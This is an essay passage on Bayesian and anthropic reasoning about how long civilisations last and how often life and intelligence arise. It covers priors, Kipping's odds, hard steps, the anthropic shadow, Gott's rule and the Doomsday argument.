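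The same thing happens in research on how often life begins. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) compares optimistic, agnostic and pessimistic priors for the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. The smallest probability allowed has almost no effect on the results from the optimistic and agnostic priors. With the pessimistic prior, however, the inferred lower bound stays close to that smallest value, so a researcher can make the bound as low as they like by reducing the value.

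### A hundred years of survival

All of this assumed that we had a finished civilisation to look at, but ours has only survived so far. The constant yearly risk that Kipping and colleagues assume gives lifetimes an exponential distribution, like those of radioactive atoms. If the average lifetime is $T$ years, the chance of lasting at least $A$ years is

$$P(\text{lifetime}\ge A)=e^{-A/T}$$

Let's take humanity's age as 100 years, roughly the time since we began sending out radio signals.

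| Average lifetime $T$ | Chance of lasting at least 100 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.00005 |
| 100 years | 0.37 |
| 1,000 years | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.9999 |

Our survival is strong evidence against very short lifetimes. It favours an average of 1,000 years over an average of ten by about 20,000 to 1. But it favours a million years over a thousand by only 1.1 to 1, and a longer average wouldn't do noticeably better, because no probability can be greater than 1. Humanity would have to reach an age of about 3,000 years before its survival favoured the million-year average by 20 to 1.

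These figures depend on when we start counting. If we count from the beginnings of farming, about 10,000 years ago, an average of 1,000 years fits our survival as badly as an average of ten did in the table. But surviving those 10,000 years is little evidence about the risks of advanced technology, because for nearly all of them nobody had the means to destroy civilisation.

The assumption of constant risk is also questionable. An older civilisation may be safer because it has learned how to survive, or in more danger because its weapons have improved. Kipping and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call their model extremely simplistic. They also show that the exponential curve fits the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record reasonably well. This makes the curve plausible, but animal families, unlike civilisations, don't develop technologies that could destroy them.

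How risk changes with age matters because we have seen only the beginning of one civilisation's lifetime. If civilisations faced no risk for their first 200 years and then a risk of 1 per cent a year, they would last about 300 years on average, yet all of them would reach the age of 100. Our survival to that age couldn't distinguish this hypothesis from one in which civilisations last a million years on average.

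### The prior decides the rest

Suppose we accept the exponential model anyway and want the probability that civilisations last more than 1,000 years on average. We need a prior for $T$. With a log-uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\,e^{-100/T}$$

We also have to choose a maximum for $T$, because otherwise the area under this curve is infinite. The area is 1.82 up to 1,000 years, 4.04 up to 10,000 years and 15.54 up to a billion years. If we cap $T$ at 10,000 years, the probability that it exceeds 1,000 is $1-1.82/4.04$, or about 55 per cent. If we cap it at a billion years, the probability is $1-1.82/15.54$, or about 88 per cent.

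Nothing we have observed favours one cap over the other, so whoever does the calculation has to choose. Setting the minimum at one year or ten makes practically no difference, because our survival has already ruled out averages that short.

Changing the shape of the prior has an even larger effect. Kipping and colleagues use a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which favours long lifetimes more than the log-uniform prior. They present it as an objective choice derived from a formula by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. But for the average of an exponential distribution, that formula gives $1/T$, which is the log-uniform prior. I therefore don't think their choice has the justification they give for it. The next table shows the probability that $T$ exceeds 1,000 years under four priors, given our 100 years of survival.

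| Prior | $T$ capped at 10,000 years | $T$ capped at a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the yearly risk, $1/T$ | 9% | 10% |
| Log-uniform | 55% | 88% |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 80% | 99.95% |
| Uniform over the average lifetime, $T$ | 92% | over 99.9999% |

The first and last rows are the most instructive. Both use a prior that spreads belief evenly, as objective Bayesians recommend, but one spreads it over yearly risks and the other over average lifetimes. These priors differ, even though a yearly risk of 1 per cent and an average lifetime of 100 years are the same hypothesis. With the higher cap, the answer is 10 per cent under one prior and near certainty under the other.

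Even a single posterior can mislead, because a pessimist could quote its peak and an optimist its average. Kipping and colleagues find that theirs peaks at twice our present age, wherever they put the cap, while its average is about a third of the cap. With an age of 100 years and a cap of a billion, the peak is at 200 years and the average is over 300 million.

*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes the philosophical debate about aliens as a debate about priors, and the debate about their fates is largely one too. The prior can determine whether a discovery is good or bad news. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that finding life elsewhere would be alarming, since it would suggest that many civilisations arise but few go on to spread. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*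 (2015) tests this argument with three priors. Two support it and the third contradicts it, although the paper describes the third as too extreme to be a very good choice. It calls all such results highly tentative, partly because there is no solid independent evidence for any prior.

Even without a prior, a single observation can give us some idea of how wrong our estimate of the average is, if we know the shape of the distribution. This qualifies a remark by von Hoerner, the astronomer who suggested in 1961 that progress would end in destruction. He said in an interview with Gearhart, in *FORUM*, that our one case is the best estimate of the average but gives us no idea how wrong the estimate is. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, recalls a problem that the statistician Charles Stein set his students in 1965. Stein showed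 that, for a single observation $X$ from a normal distribution, the interval from $-c|X|$ to $c|X|$ will contain the true mean as reliably as we like if $c$ is large enough. For 95 per cent reliability $c$ has to be nearly 10, so an observation of 5 gives an interval from about −50 to 50.

A prior guess is useful even for confidence intervals. *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* considers intervals whose width depends on how far the observation is from a number picked in advance. The best number to pick is our prior guess of the mean, which the paper remarks looks like "Bayesianism sneaking in".

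For our unfinished civilisation, this kind of reasoning gives only a lower limit. If the average lifetime were below about 33 years, we would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century. There is no upper limit, because a civilisation with a longer average lifetime is always at least as likely to have got this far. (Gott's rule for durations does give one, but it needs the further assumption that we are observing our civilisation at a random moment in its life.)

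### What a second case would add

Suppose we add a second, independently chosen civilisation to the randomly chosen one that destroyed itself. If the second also destroyed itself, the probability that the next would do so would rise from 67 to 75 per cent under Laplace's rule, and from 89 to 94 per cent under Haldane's. If the second ended in some other way, both probabilities would fall to 50 per cent, as would the one from the prior with two opposite laws. A single exception refutes any universal law, and with it the assumption that made these three priors disagree. We would therefore learn most from the second case if it differed from the first.

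How much we could learn about lifetimes from a second civilisation depends on whether it has ended. If we found one that was 100 years old and still alive, its survival would give another likelihood ratio of 1.1. The combined ratio would be 1.2 in favour of a million-year average lifetime over a thousand-year one, which would hardly change anyone's mind.

A finished lifetime would be far more informative. Kipping and colleagues give the probability density for a civilisation that lasted exactly $L$ years:

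$$\frac{1}{T}\,e^{-L/T}$$

Learning that a randomly chosen civilisation had ended after 300 years would favour an average of 1,000 years over an average of a million by about 740 to 1, since a civilisation that typically lasts a million years will rarely end so soon. Combined with our own survival and the log-uniform prior, this observation would lower the probability that $T$ exceeds 1,000 years from 55 to about 30 per cent with the lower cap, and from 88 to about 33 per cent with the higher one. The choice of cap would then hardly matter, but the choice of prior still would, since the four priors in the table would give probabilities from 6 to 95 per cent with the higher cap.

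Any civilisation we detect is unlikely to be a random pick. Kipping and colleagues point out that longer-lasting civilisations have more time to be noticed. They compare this to an old forest, where trees over 1,000 years old might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there but 10 per cent of those standing at any one time. In their model, the civilisations we detect last twice as long on average as civilisations in general.

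The bias can be much worse if civilisations vary more than the exponential model allows. Suppose 99 in 100 last 1,000 years and the remaining one lasts a million. At any given time, about 91 per cent of living civilisations would be long-lived ones. The first signal we received would probably come from one of these, and we could easily conclude that long survival was normal.

The two cases also have to be independent. Cleland explains that biologists have this problem with life itself, because all known life on Earth descends from a common ancestor, so its millions of species are a single example of life. *Different is More* (2018) works out how discovering new inhabited planets should change our minds about where life can exist. It multiplies the evidence from each discovery as if the discoveries were independent, but warns that they may not be if astronomers search very selectively. Two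 civilisations might not be independent either. If one had founded the other, they might have shared the same weapons and weaknesses. If the second was bound to meet the same fate as the first, finding it would tell us nothing new about the proportion, and Laplace's rule should still give two thirds.

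## What changes when the one case observed is our own?

Anyone who asks how often planets produce intelligent life already lives on a planet that produced it. We therefore can't treat our civilisation as one picked at random, from which we could learn something about how common civilisations are.

Suppose that either one suitable planet in ten produces intelligent life, or only one in a billion does. If astronomers chose a suitable planet at random and found intelligent life there, the discovery would favour "one in ten" by 100 million to one. But when intelligent beings examine their own planet, they are certain to find intelligent life on it, whichever hypothesis is true:

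$$\frac{P(\text{observers find intelligent life at home}\mid\text{one in ten})}{P(\text{observers find intelligent life at home}\mid\text{one in a billion})}=\frac{1}{1}=1$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves everyone with the prior they started with.

This calculation assumes that observers exist somewhere. If life were rare enough, there might be none. Brewer and colleagues conclude that our existence is evidence only against hypotheses under which the universe would probably have no observers. They illustrate this with a universe that has a million suitable sites. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing observers, at least one site almost certainly will. If each site's chance is one in a million, the probability of observers arising anywhere is 63 per cent, and if it is one in a billion, the probability is 0.1 per cent. Our existence therefore favours one in a thousand over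 one in a million by only 1.6 to 1, but over one in a billion by 1,000 to 1. The real universe may have vastly more sites. With $10^{20}$ of them, observers would almost certainly arise somewhere even if each site's chance were one in a billion billion.

### Two rules for counting oneself

Some philosophers think our existence is much stronger evidence than this. According to the *self-indication assumption*, a hypothesis gains support in proportion to the number of observers it implies, because more observers mean more chances for any particular one to exist. If two theories of the universe fit the physics equally well, but one implies a thousand times as many people, then by this rule you should favour that theory by 1,000 to 1 simply because you exist.

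Critics call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, who, without looking through a telescope, can tell astronomers that the galaxy is full of life. Brewer and colleagues calculate what Alice, the prisoner who knows almost nothing about the world outside her cell, would believe. She starts with a log-uniform prior for the probability that life arises at a suitable site. If she treats every site as another chance for her to have existed, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that the probability is above one in a thousand.

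The rival rule is the *self-sampling assumption*, which Bostrom has discussed at length. Under this rule, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Your existence is no more probable in a universe with more observers, so you judge a hypothesis by the proportion of observers who would see what you see if it were true. The Doomsday argument, which estimates how many people will ever live, relies on this rule. The rule's main difficulty is choosing the reference class, because it isn't obvious whether you should count as a random human, a random conscious being or a random astronomer.

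The rules differ on whether you might never have existed. On the self-indication view, you might not have, and you were more likely to exist in a universe with more observers. The self-sampling view takes it as given that somebody would be asking the question, so you have learned only which observer you are.

Brewer and colleagues combine the two in a method they call Full Indexical Conditioning. ("Indexical" information is information about who, where or when you are.) They compare it to running a simulation of a universe. If any beings arise in it, the program selects one at random and prints out everything that being knows. Suppose there are $M$ observers, and each has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of having exactly Alice's memories. Then

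$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected})=(\epsilon M)\times\frac{1}{M}=\epsilon$$

As long as there is at least one observer, the number of observers cancels out, so Alice no longer has a reason to believe in a crowded universe. Brewer and colleagues also argue that the reference class stops mattering if it is large enough for the question and we ask about proportions instead of population sizes.

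The statistician Radford Neal, whose work inspired the method, prefers to leave out the selection step, which restores Alice's confident conclusion. Brewer and colleagues count that conclusion against Neal's approach. A supporter of self-indication could accept it, and it is hard to see what observation would settle the disagreement.

### Life's early start

Life on Earth began early, within the first few hundred million years after the planet became habitable. Many scientists have inferred from this that life starts easily. In 2002 the astronomers Lineweaver and Davis concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of life arising on an Earth-like planet is above 13 per cent.

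Evolution took nearly four billion years to get from the first cells to people who could study them. If it always takes that long, a planet as old as ours where life began late would not yet have anyone able to study its history. Anyone who does study the history of their own planet, if it is about as old as ours, would therefore find that life began early there, even if life hardly ever begins on other planets.

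Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence is left after allowing for this. They assume that life has a constant chance of arising in any given period while conditions are right. Let $a$ be the time life took to appear and $b$ the longest it could have taken for us to be here now. If life arises quickly, it is almost certain to appear within $a$. If it arises very slowly, and we know only that it did so within $b$, every moment is equally likely, so the chance that it appeared within $a$ is $a/b$. The likelihood ratio in favour of a quick origin is therefore

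$$\frac{1}{a/b}=\frac{b}{a}$$

On optimistic assumptions, life took 200 million years to start and could have taken three billion, a ratio of 15. On conservative assumptions, it took 800 million years and could have taken only 900 million, a ratio of 1.1. So the early start may be fairly good evidence or almost none, depending largely on how much time evolution needs.

Even with the optimistic ratio, the result depends heavily on the prior. Spiegel and Turner ask how likely it is that life takes more than a billion years to arise on average. With a log-uniform prior over rates from one origin per trillion years to one per million years, they find that the evidence lowers the probability from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. If they instead spread belief evenly over rates, the probability starts at 0.1 per cent and falls further. If they spread belief evenly over average waiting times, the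 probability starts at 99.9 per cent and stays above 99 per cent.

Lineweaver and Davis had in effect used a prior that favoured high rates, and Spiegel and Turner attribute the optimistic result mostly to that prior. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had already concluded that life's early start on Earth is some evidence that life is common, but is compatible with life having begun only once in the universe.

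### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to pick a figure for how long intelligence takes to evolve. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) estimates that time together with the rate at which life begins. Its model has two random processes, the origin of life and then the evolution of intelligence, and both have to finish before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

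Let $T$ be the length of the habitable period and $t$ the time until the first evidence of life. Suppose that intelligence evolves very slowly. If life begins quickly, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in $T$. We can date it, relative to the true origin of life, only to within a window of length $t$, so the probability of what we observe is $t/T$. If life is slow too, every pair of waiting times that fits into $T$ is equally likely. On a graph these pairs fill a triangle of area $T^2/2$, and our observation is a square of area $t^2$ inside it. The ratio is

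$$\frac{t/T}{2t^2/T^2}=\frac{T}{2t}$$

If intelligence evolves faster than this, the ratio goes up, so Kipping treats it as a minimum. An early start is still some evidence that life arises quickly. If two slow processes had to happen in turn and both finished within the habitable period, the first would finish on average a third of the way through and the second two thirds. Life on Earth appeared in the first fifth at the latest.

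Kipping assumes that the oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago and that the Earth will stay habitable for another 0.9 billion years, so $T$ is about 5.3 billion years. The odds then depend on the date of the earliest evidence of life. The last row comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025), which uses a new date for the last common ancestor of all living things.

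| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for a quick origin |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites (layered structures built by microbes) in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals, a disputed sign of life | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor, dated from genes | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Kipping calls odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, though odds of 13 to 1 would fall short of the stricter threshold of 20 to 1. With the new date, the odds stay above 11 to 1 however long the Earth remains habitable. They stay at 10 to 1 or more even if an unknown civilisation arose hundreds of millions of years ago, as in the Silurian hypothesis. Kipping warns that the estimate of the date is recent and may not hold up, and that conditions like the Earth's may be very rare.

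These odds apply to someone who started with no preference between a quick origin and a slow one. Someone who initially thought a slow origin 13 times as likely as a quick one would now consider the two equally likely.

Kipping finds only weak evidence, with odds of about 3 to 2, that intelligence would rarely evolve again if we reran the Earth's history. These odds compare very slow evolution with the whole range of possible rates. The record clearly rules out only the possibility that intelligence typically evolves very quickly, because it took billions of years on the Earth.

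### Why rare life survives the evidence

Full Indexical Conditioning can be applied to the early start as well. Suppose there are $N$ habitable planets, life arises on each at a rate $\lambda$ until a time $T$, and on ours it arose at time $t$. Brewer and colleagues find that the likelihood of each rate is proportional to

$$\left(1-e^{-N\lambda T}\right)\times\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}$$

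The first factor is the probability that life arises anywhere. The second is the probability density for life arising at time $t$, given that it arises before $T$. The formula combines the likelihoods that Brewer and Kipping used. The two likelihoods are compatible, but differ in which facts count as background and which as new evidence.

With $t$ at half a billion years, $T$ at ten billion and a million planets, the best-fitting rate is two origins per billion years. But it is favoured by only about 7 to 1 over a rate so low that just one planet in 10,000 ever has life. A rate that gives one in 100,000 fits as well as one that gives one in 10,000. The likelihood starts to fall again only when life is so rare that a million planets would probably have none, and in a larger universe that would happen at an even lower rate. Brewer and colleagues therefore conclude that the early start doesn't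 rule out pessimistic estimates. A pessimist whose prior covers many very low rates can keep most of them. The derivation assumes that every inhabited planet ends up with the same number of observers, however early life began there, which Brewer and colleagues admit may be unrealistic.

A second origin of life would be much more informative than our own. As Spiegel and Turner point out, our existence guarantees that we find life on our own planet, but not on a neighbouring one. If life arises once in a trillion years on average, and Mars was habitable for half a billion years, the chance that life began there is about one in 2,000. Finding that it had begun there independently would favour a quick origin over such a slow one by about 2,000 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 at best from our own early start.

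### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from our late arrival that intelligent life is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his argument before criticising it. Humans appeared when the Earth was about five billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in all. If biology and the physics of stars have nothing directly to do with each other, as Carter thought, it is odd that these figures are within a factor of two.

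Carter chose the explanation that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than the Sun lasts. In that case, almost no planets produce observers, and the few that do produce them before their star dies, often late in its life. If intelligence typically took far less time than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence, which Carter thought implausible without further evidence.

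Carter proposed that intelligence took so long to evolve because evolution had to pass through one or more *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the time available. The chance of completing $n$ such steps by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets where all $n$ steps happen in time, the last comes on average a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the way through the habitable period. One hard step would put us halfway through, and four would put us 80 per cent of the way.

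Carter thought there were one or two steps. Later models suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for land plants, in one to two billion years, long before the Sun dies. If so, we are 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits a larger number of steps. Mills and colleagues list the most popular candidates as the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The model also predicts that the steps will be roughly evenly spaced, and these five are, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years.

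The spacing gives some support to the model, though biologists already knew the dates when they chose the candidates. We also can't infer from it how hard the steps were. On the lucky planets, a step that normally takes 100 billion years would happen at much the same time as one that normally takes 100 trillion, so intelligent life could be a thousand times rarer and our history would look the same.

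Hard steps also weaken Kipping's result. The minimum of 13 to 1 is based on treating the evolution of intelligence as a single process. If intelligence took four hard steps, an early origin of life would be less surprising even if the origin of life was a hard step too, because all five steps would have to fit into the same period. The same calculation then gives odds of about 5.6 to 1.

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They reject Carter's assumption that life evolved independently of its planet. The Earth took billions of years to build up enough oxygen for animals like us. On this view, we arrived late because the conditions we need arose late, and intelligence might evolve fairly reliably wherever those conditions arise.

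They also have to explain why each candidate step seems to have happened only once. It may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Plants and algae descend from cells that took in photosynthetic bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have heard of them. Alternatively, whatever evolved first may have taken all the room, or destroyed the conditions in which it arose. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, would have prevented life from starting again in the way it first did.

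Mills and colleagues offer geologists and biologists a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, though they don't claim to have refuted that model. If they are right, our late arrival is not much evidence that intelligence is rare. Kipping's odds of 3 to 2 would also lose most of their basis, because Kipping assumed that the chance of intelligence evolving stayed constant.

### The anthropic shadow

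A similar problem affects evidence about how civilisations end. The geological record cannot show us a catastrophe that wiped us out, because we would not be here to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of catastrophic risk based on the Earth's past will therefore tend to be too low.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe had a probability $P$ of happening during some past period, and our ancestors would have survived it with probability $Q$. The probability that survivors will find the catastrophe in their past is

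$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is 50 per cent and $Q$ is 10 per cent, this is about 9 per cent, so only one surviving world in eleven has the catastrophe in its history. The true probability is 5.5 times that proportion. If nobody could have survived the catastrophe, no survivor will find it in their past, however probable it was.

The argument applies to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but less so where we have evidence from elsewhere. Astronomers can, for instance, count exploding stars in other galaxies, where they had no effect on whether humans evolved. Our existence may also have depended on some catastrophes. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) suggests that the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had to be within a narrow range of sizes for humans to evolve when they did.

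The clearest case is the risk that a particle collider might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and much else. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered this risk and were reassured because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. But if such a collapse had happened here, nobody would be around to notice, so Ćirković and colleagues think that our survival provides no reassurance. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an estimate based on the ages of planets, which avoids this problem. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which implies that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

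### Is the shadow real?

A reader raised a good objection under the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, which uses the shadow argument to defend predictions of doom. In the reader's example, each person has a blue tile and tosses a biased coin hundreds of times. If the coin ever comes up heads, someone will probably paint the tile red. People whose tile is still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. Yet they should estimate the bias by counting heads, because the colour of the tile depends only on the tosses, which they have already seen. Similarly, once we know which catastrophes happened, we learn nothing more about how probable they were from having survived them.

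The post's author replied that you can see a red tile but can't see yourself dead. The reader didn't understand why this difference should change the calculation.

Suppose the probability of the catastrophe was either 50 or 10 per cent, the chance of surviving it was 10 per cent, and geologists find no sign that it happened. A history without the catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 if the risk was high and 0.9 if it was low, so the record favours the lower risk by 1.8 to 1. If we take our survival for granted and ask how often survivors have a clean record, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.99, and the ratio is only 1.09. This second calculation leaves out the evidence from our survival itself, which is 1.65 times as probable if the risk was low. According to the objection, the shadow argument makes the same omission.

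Whether to count our own survival as evidence depends partly on which rule we use for counting ourselves. With self-indication, we always include it. With self-sampling, we may have to leave it out if there are many planets and all of them face the same risk, because there will be plenty of survivors on either hypothesis. But if the risk differs from planet to planet, most survivors will live on the safer ones, so a randomly selected survivor should count survival as evidence that their own planet is safe. This brings the ratio back to 1.8.

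The objection therefore seems right for volcanoes and asteroids, since some planets must have more of them than others. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further, arguing that the shadow doesn't bias estimates based on the historical record at all. The shadow is harder to dismiss for vacuum collapse, because the same physics applies everywhere. A general claim about how long civilisations last is also about a risk they share. Someone who prefers self-sampling might therefore make a small change to the ratio we got from a century of survival, reducing it from 1.1 to 1.

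### Two hundred thousand years of survival

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. Like Kipping and colleagues, they assume that the risk is the same every year. If it were one in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they consider a higher risk almost impossible. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the second limit becomes one in 870,000.

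They then test whether selection could have misled them. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, so anyone able to date fossils was bound to find a long history. If becoming an observer is a single event that may happen at any time, accounting for this selection raises the limits by less than a factor of two, even if the event normally takes billions of years. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years but normally needed a million years to produce scientists. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a much shorter history than the one we find.

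The bias is severe only if scientists almost never appear early in a species' history. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to produce scientists, our surviving that long would be no evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a severe bias implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, our species would have had about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. To explain our history by such luck, we would have to believe that the early development of science was even less likely. Yet people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

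Other evidence, which depends less on our own survival, supports the same conclusion. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a two-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, and related human species typically lasted between 600,000 and 1 million years. Ćirković and colleagues mention that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, which would have brought it very close to extinction. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

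The limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that these are more dangerous. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction in that year alone was over four times their most cautious limit. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and they admit that estimates of human-made risks are much more speculative.

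A civilisation could also end without everyone dying, so a low risk of extinction doesn't guarantee that it will last. We have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, which is too short a time to rule out a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that would end civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would have only an even chance of lasting another seventy years.

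## Can our date in history or the silent sky stand in for a test?

We can infer little about the dangers of new technology from our survival so far. Some theorists think we can forecast humanity's future anyway, from our position in history or from astronomers having found no other civilisations. Neither kind of forecast needs any data about how civilisations have ended.

### Gott's rule

In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, the astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how long it would stand. He ignored politics and assumed only that he was seeing the wall at a random moment in its lifetime. He later published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

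Let $t$ be how long something has lasted so far, $D$ how long it will last in all, and $f=t/D$ the fraction of its life that has passed. If now is a random moment, every value of $f$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so there is a 95 per cent chance that $f$ is between 1/40 and 39/40. The time left is $D-t$, which gives

$$\frac{\text{future}}{\text{past}}=\frac{D-t}{t}=\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The ratio of future to past is 39 when $f$ is 1/40, and 1/39 when $f$ is 39/40. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

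For the Wall, this meant between two and a half months and 312 years more. It fell twenty years later. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so by the same rule our species has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. Gott also reports that in 1993 three mathematicians applied the rule to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They predicted it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years more, and it lost power three and a half years later.

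The rule gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation with a log-uniform prior for $D$, although it doesn't seem to need a prior. If something lasts $D$ years, the probability density for finding it at age $t$ is $1/D$. Multiplying this by the prior, which is also proportional to $1/D$, gives a posterior proportional to $1/D^2$. The probability that the total duration exceeds $k$ times the present age is therefore $1/k$. Someone who knows how long similar things last should use a different prior and will get a different answer.

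Gott accepts some limits of this kind. Guests who apply the rule five minutes after a wedding will conclude that the marriage has an even chance of ending within the next five minutes. They are wrong because they came to see the marriage begin, so they aren't observing it at a random moment. Gott recommends the rule mainly for things like the human race, for which we have no statistics.

The forecast also depends on which lifespan we are estimating. If we count our civilisation from the first radio signals, about a century ago, it has between two and a half and 3,900 years left. If we count from the beginnings of farming, it has between 256 and 390,000. These forecasts don't strictly contradict the one for our species, since people could survive without radio. But the upper limit of the radio forecast is below the lower limit of the species forecast, so anyone who expects humanity and its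 technology to end together has to choose between them.

### Why the rule often works

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day the 1993 paper appeared. The 95 per cent range was right for 94.55 per cent of them. The rule also did well with the 44 shows running on or off Broadway that day, 38 of which had closed by 2002. If we divide each show's run into twenty equal parts and count how many shows were in each part that day, the counts range from zero to four, with no obvious pattern.

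We should expect results like these even if the rule is useless for any particular case. In a population of steady size, about 95 per cent of people are in the middle 95 per cent of their lives, and Gott's rule will be right for them. But it also gives an 80-year-old one chance in forty of living another 3,120 years, and a month-old baby an even chance of dying within a month. Being right on average over people of all ages doesn't make the rule reliable for humanity at its particular age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, similarly concludes that Gott's proposal contains a grain of truth but can't predict everything he applies it to.

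The philosopher Elliott Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, calls the range from 1/39 to 39 a very weak test. It is like checking whether a coin is fair by seeing if 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. The random-moment assumption also makes more specific predictions, such as that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted fifty years should last more than 1,950 years longer. Sober doesn't count such regimes, but he bets that far fewer last that long, and he is surely right.

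Sober cites data on extinction against Gott's rule, which implies that older groups of animals should have longer left than younger ones. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that within various larger groups, the chance that a genus or family would die out didn't depend on its age. This is good evidence that the rule isn't a general law. It is less decisive for our species, as Sober concedes, because Van Valen studied genera and families and compared them only with their own relatives. If we mixed hardy groups with fragile ones, the older survivors would tend to be the hardy ones and would last longer. Age can therefore be some evidence of durability when we don't know what kind of thing we are looking at, which is true of our civilisation.

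### The Doomsday argument

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, credits the physicist Brandon Carter with a related argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed. This argument counts people instead of years. Leslie imagines an urn in which one ball has your name on it. Someone draws balls without putting them back, and yours is the seventh. The probability of this is 1/20 if the urn held twenty balls and 1/1,000 if it held a thousand, so the draw favours the smaller number by 50 to 1.

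Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, estimates that about 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that either 200 billion people will ever live or 200 trillion will. If you are equally likely to be any one of them, the probability of having exactly your place in the order of births is 1,000 times as high if the total is 200 billion. Suppose you had thought there was only a 1 per cent chance of such an early end. The update is then

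$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1{,}000\approx 10.1$$

These odds amount to a probability of about 91 per cent. The argument doesn't identify any particular danger, so it applies to whatever estimate you began with.

The result changes if we sample something other than people. If we are at a random moment in our species' history, our species has an even chance of lasting less than another 200,000 years. If we are at a random place in the order of births, there is an even chance that fewer than 100 billion more people will be born, which would take 770 years at about 130 million births a year. The forum post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* counts time spent observing, so that a long life counts for more than a short one, and gets about 200 years. Sober points out that moments and births can't both be random samples, because births aren't spread evenly over history.

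Simpson defends the argument against the charge that its reference class is arbitrary. Someone born in Scotland can count how many Scots, Europeans or people in general were born further south, and each number is a reasonable estimate of how many in that group were born further north. The estimates differ because they describe different groups. The method fails only if we choose a boundary because it is close to us. Few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but we can't infer from this that few more will be born, because there is always some recent landmark to count from.

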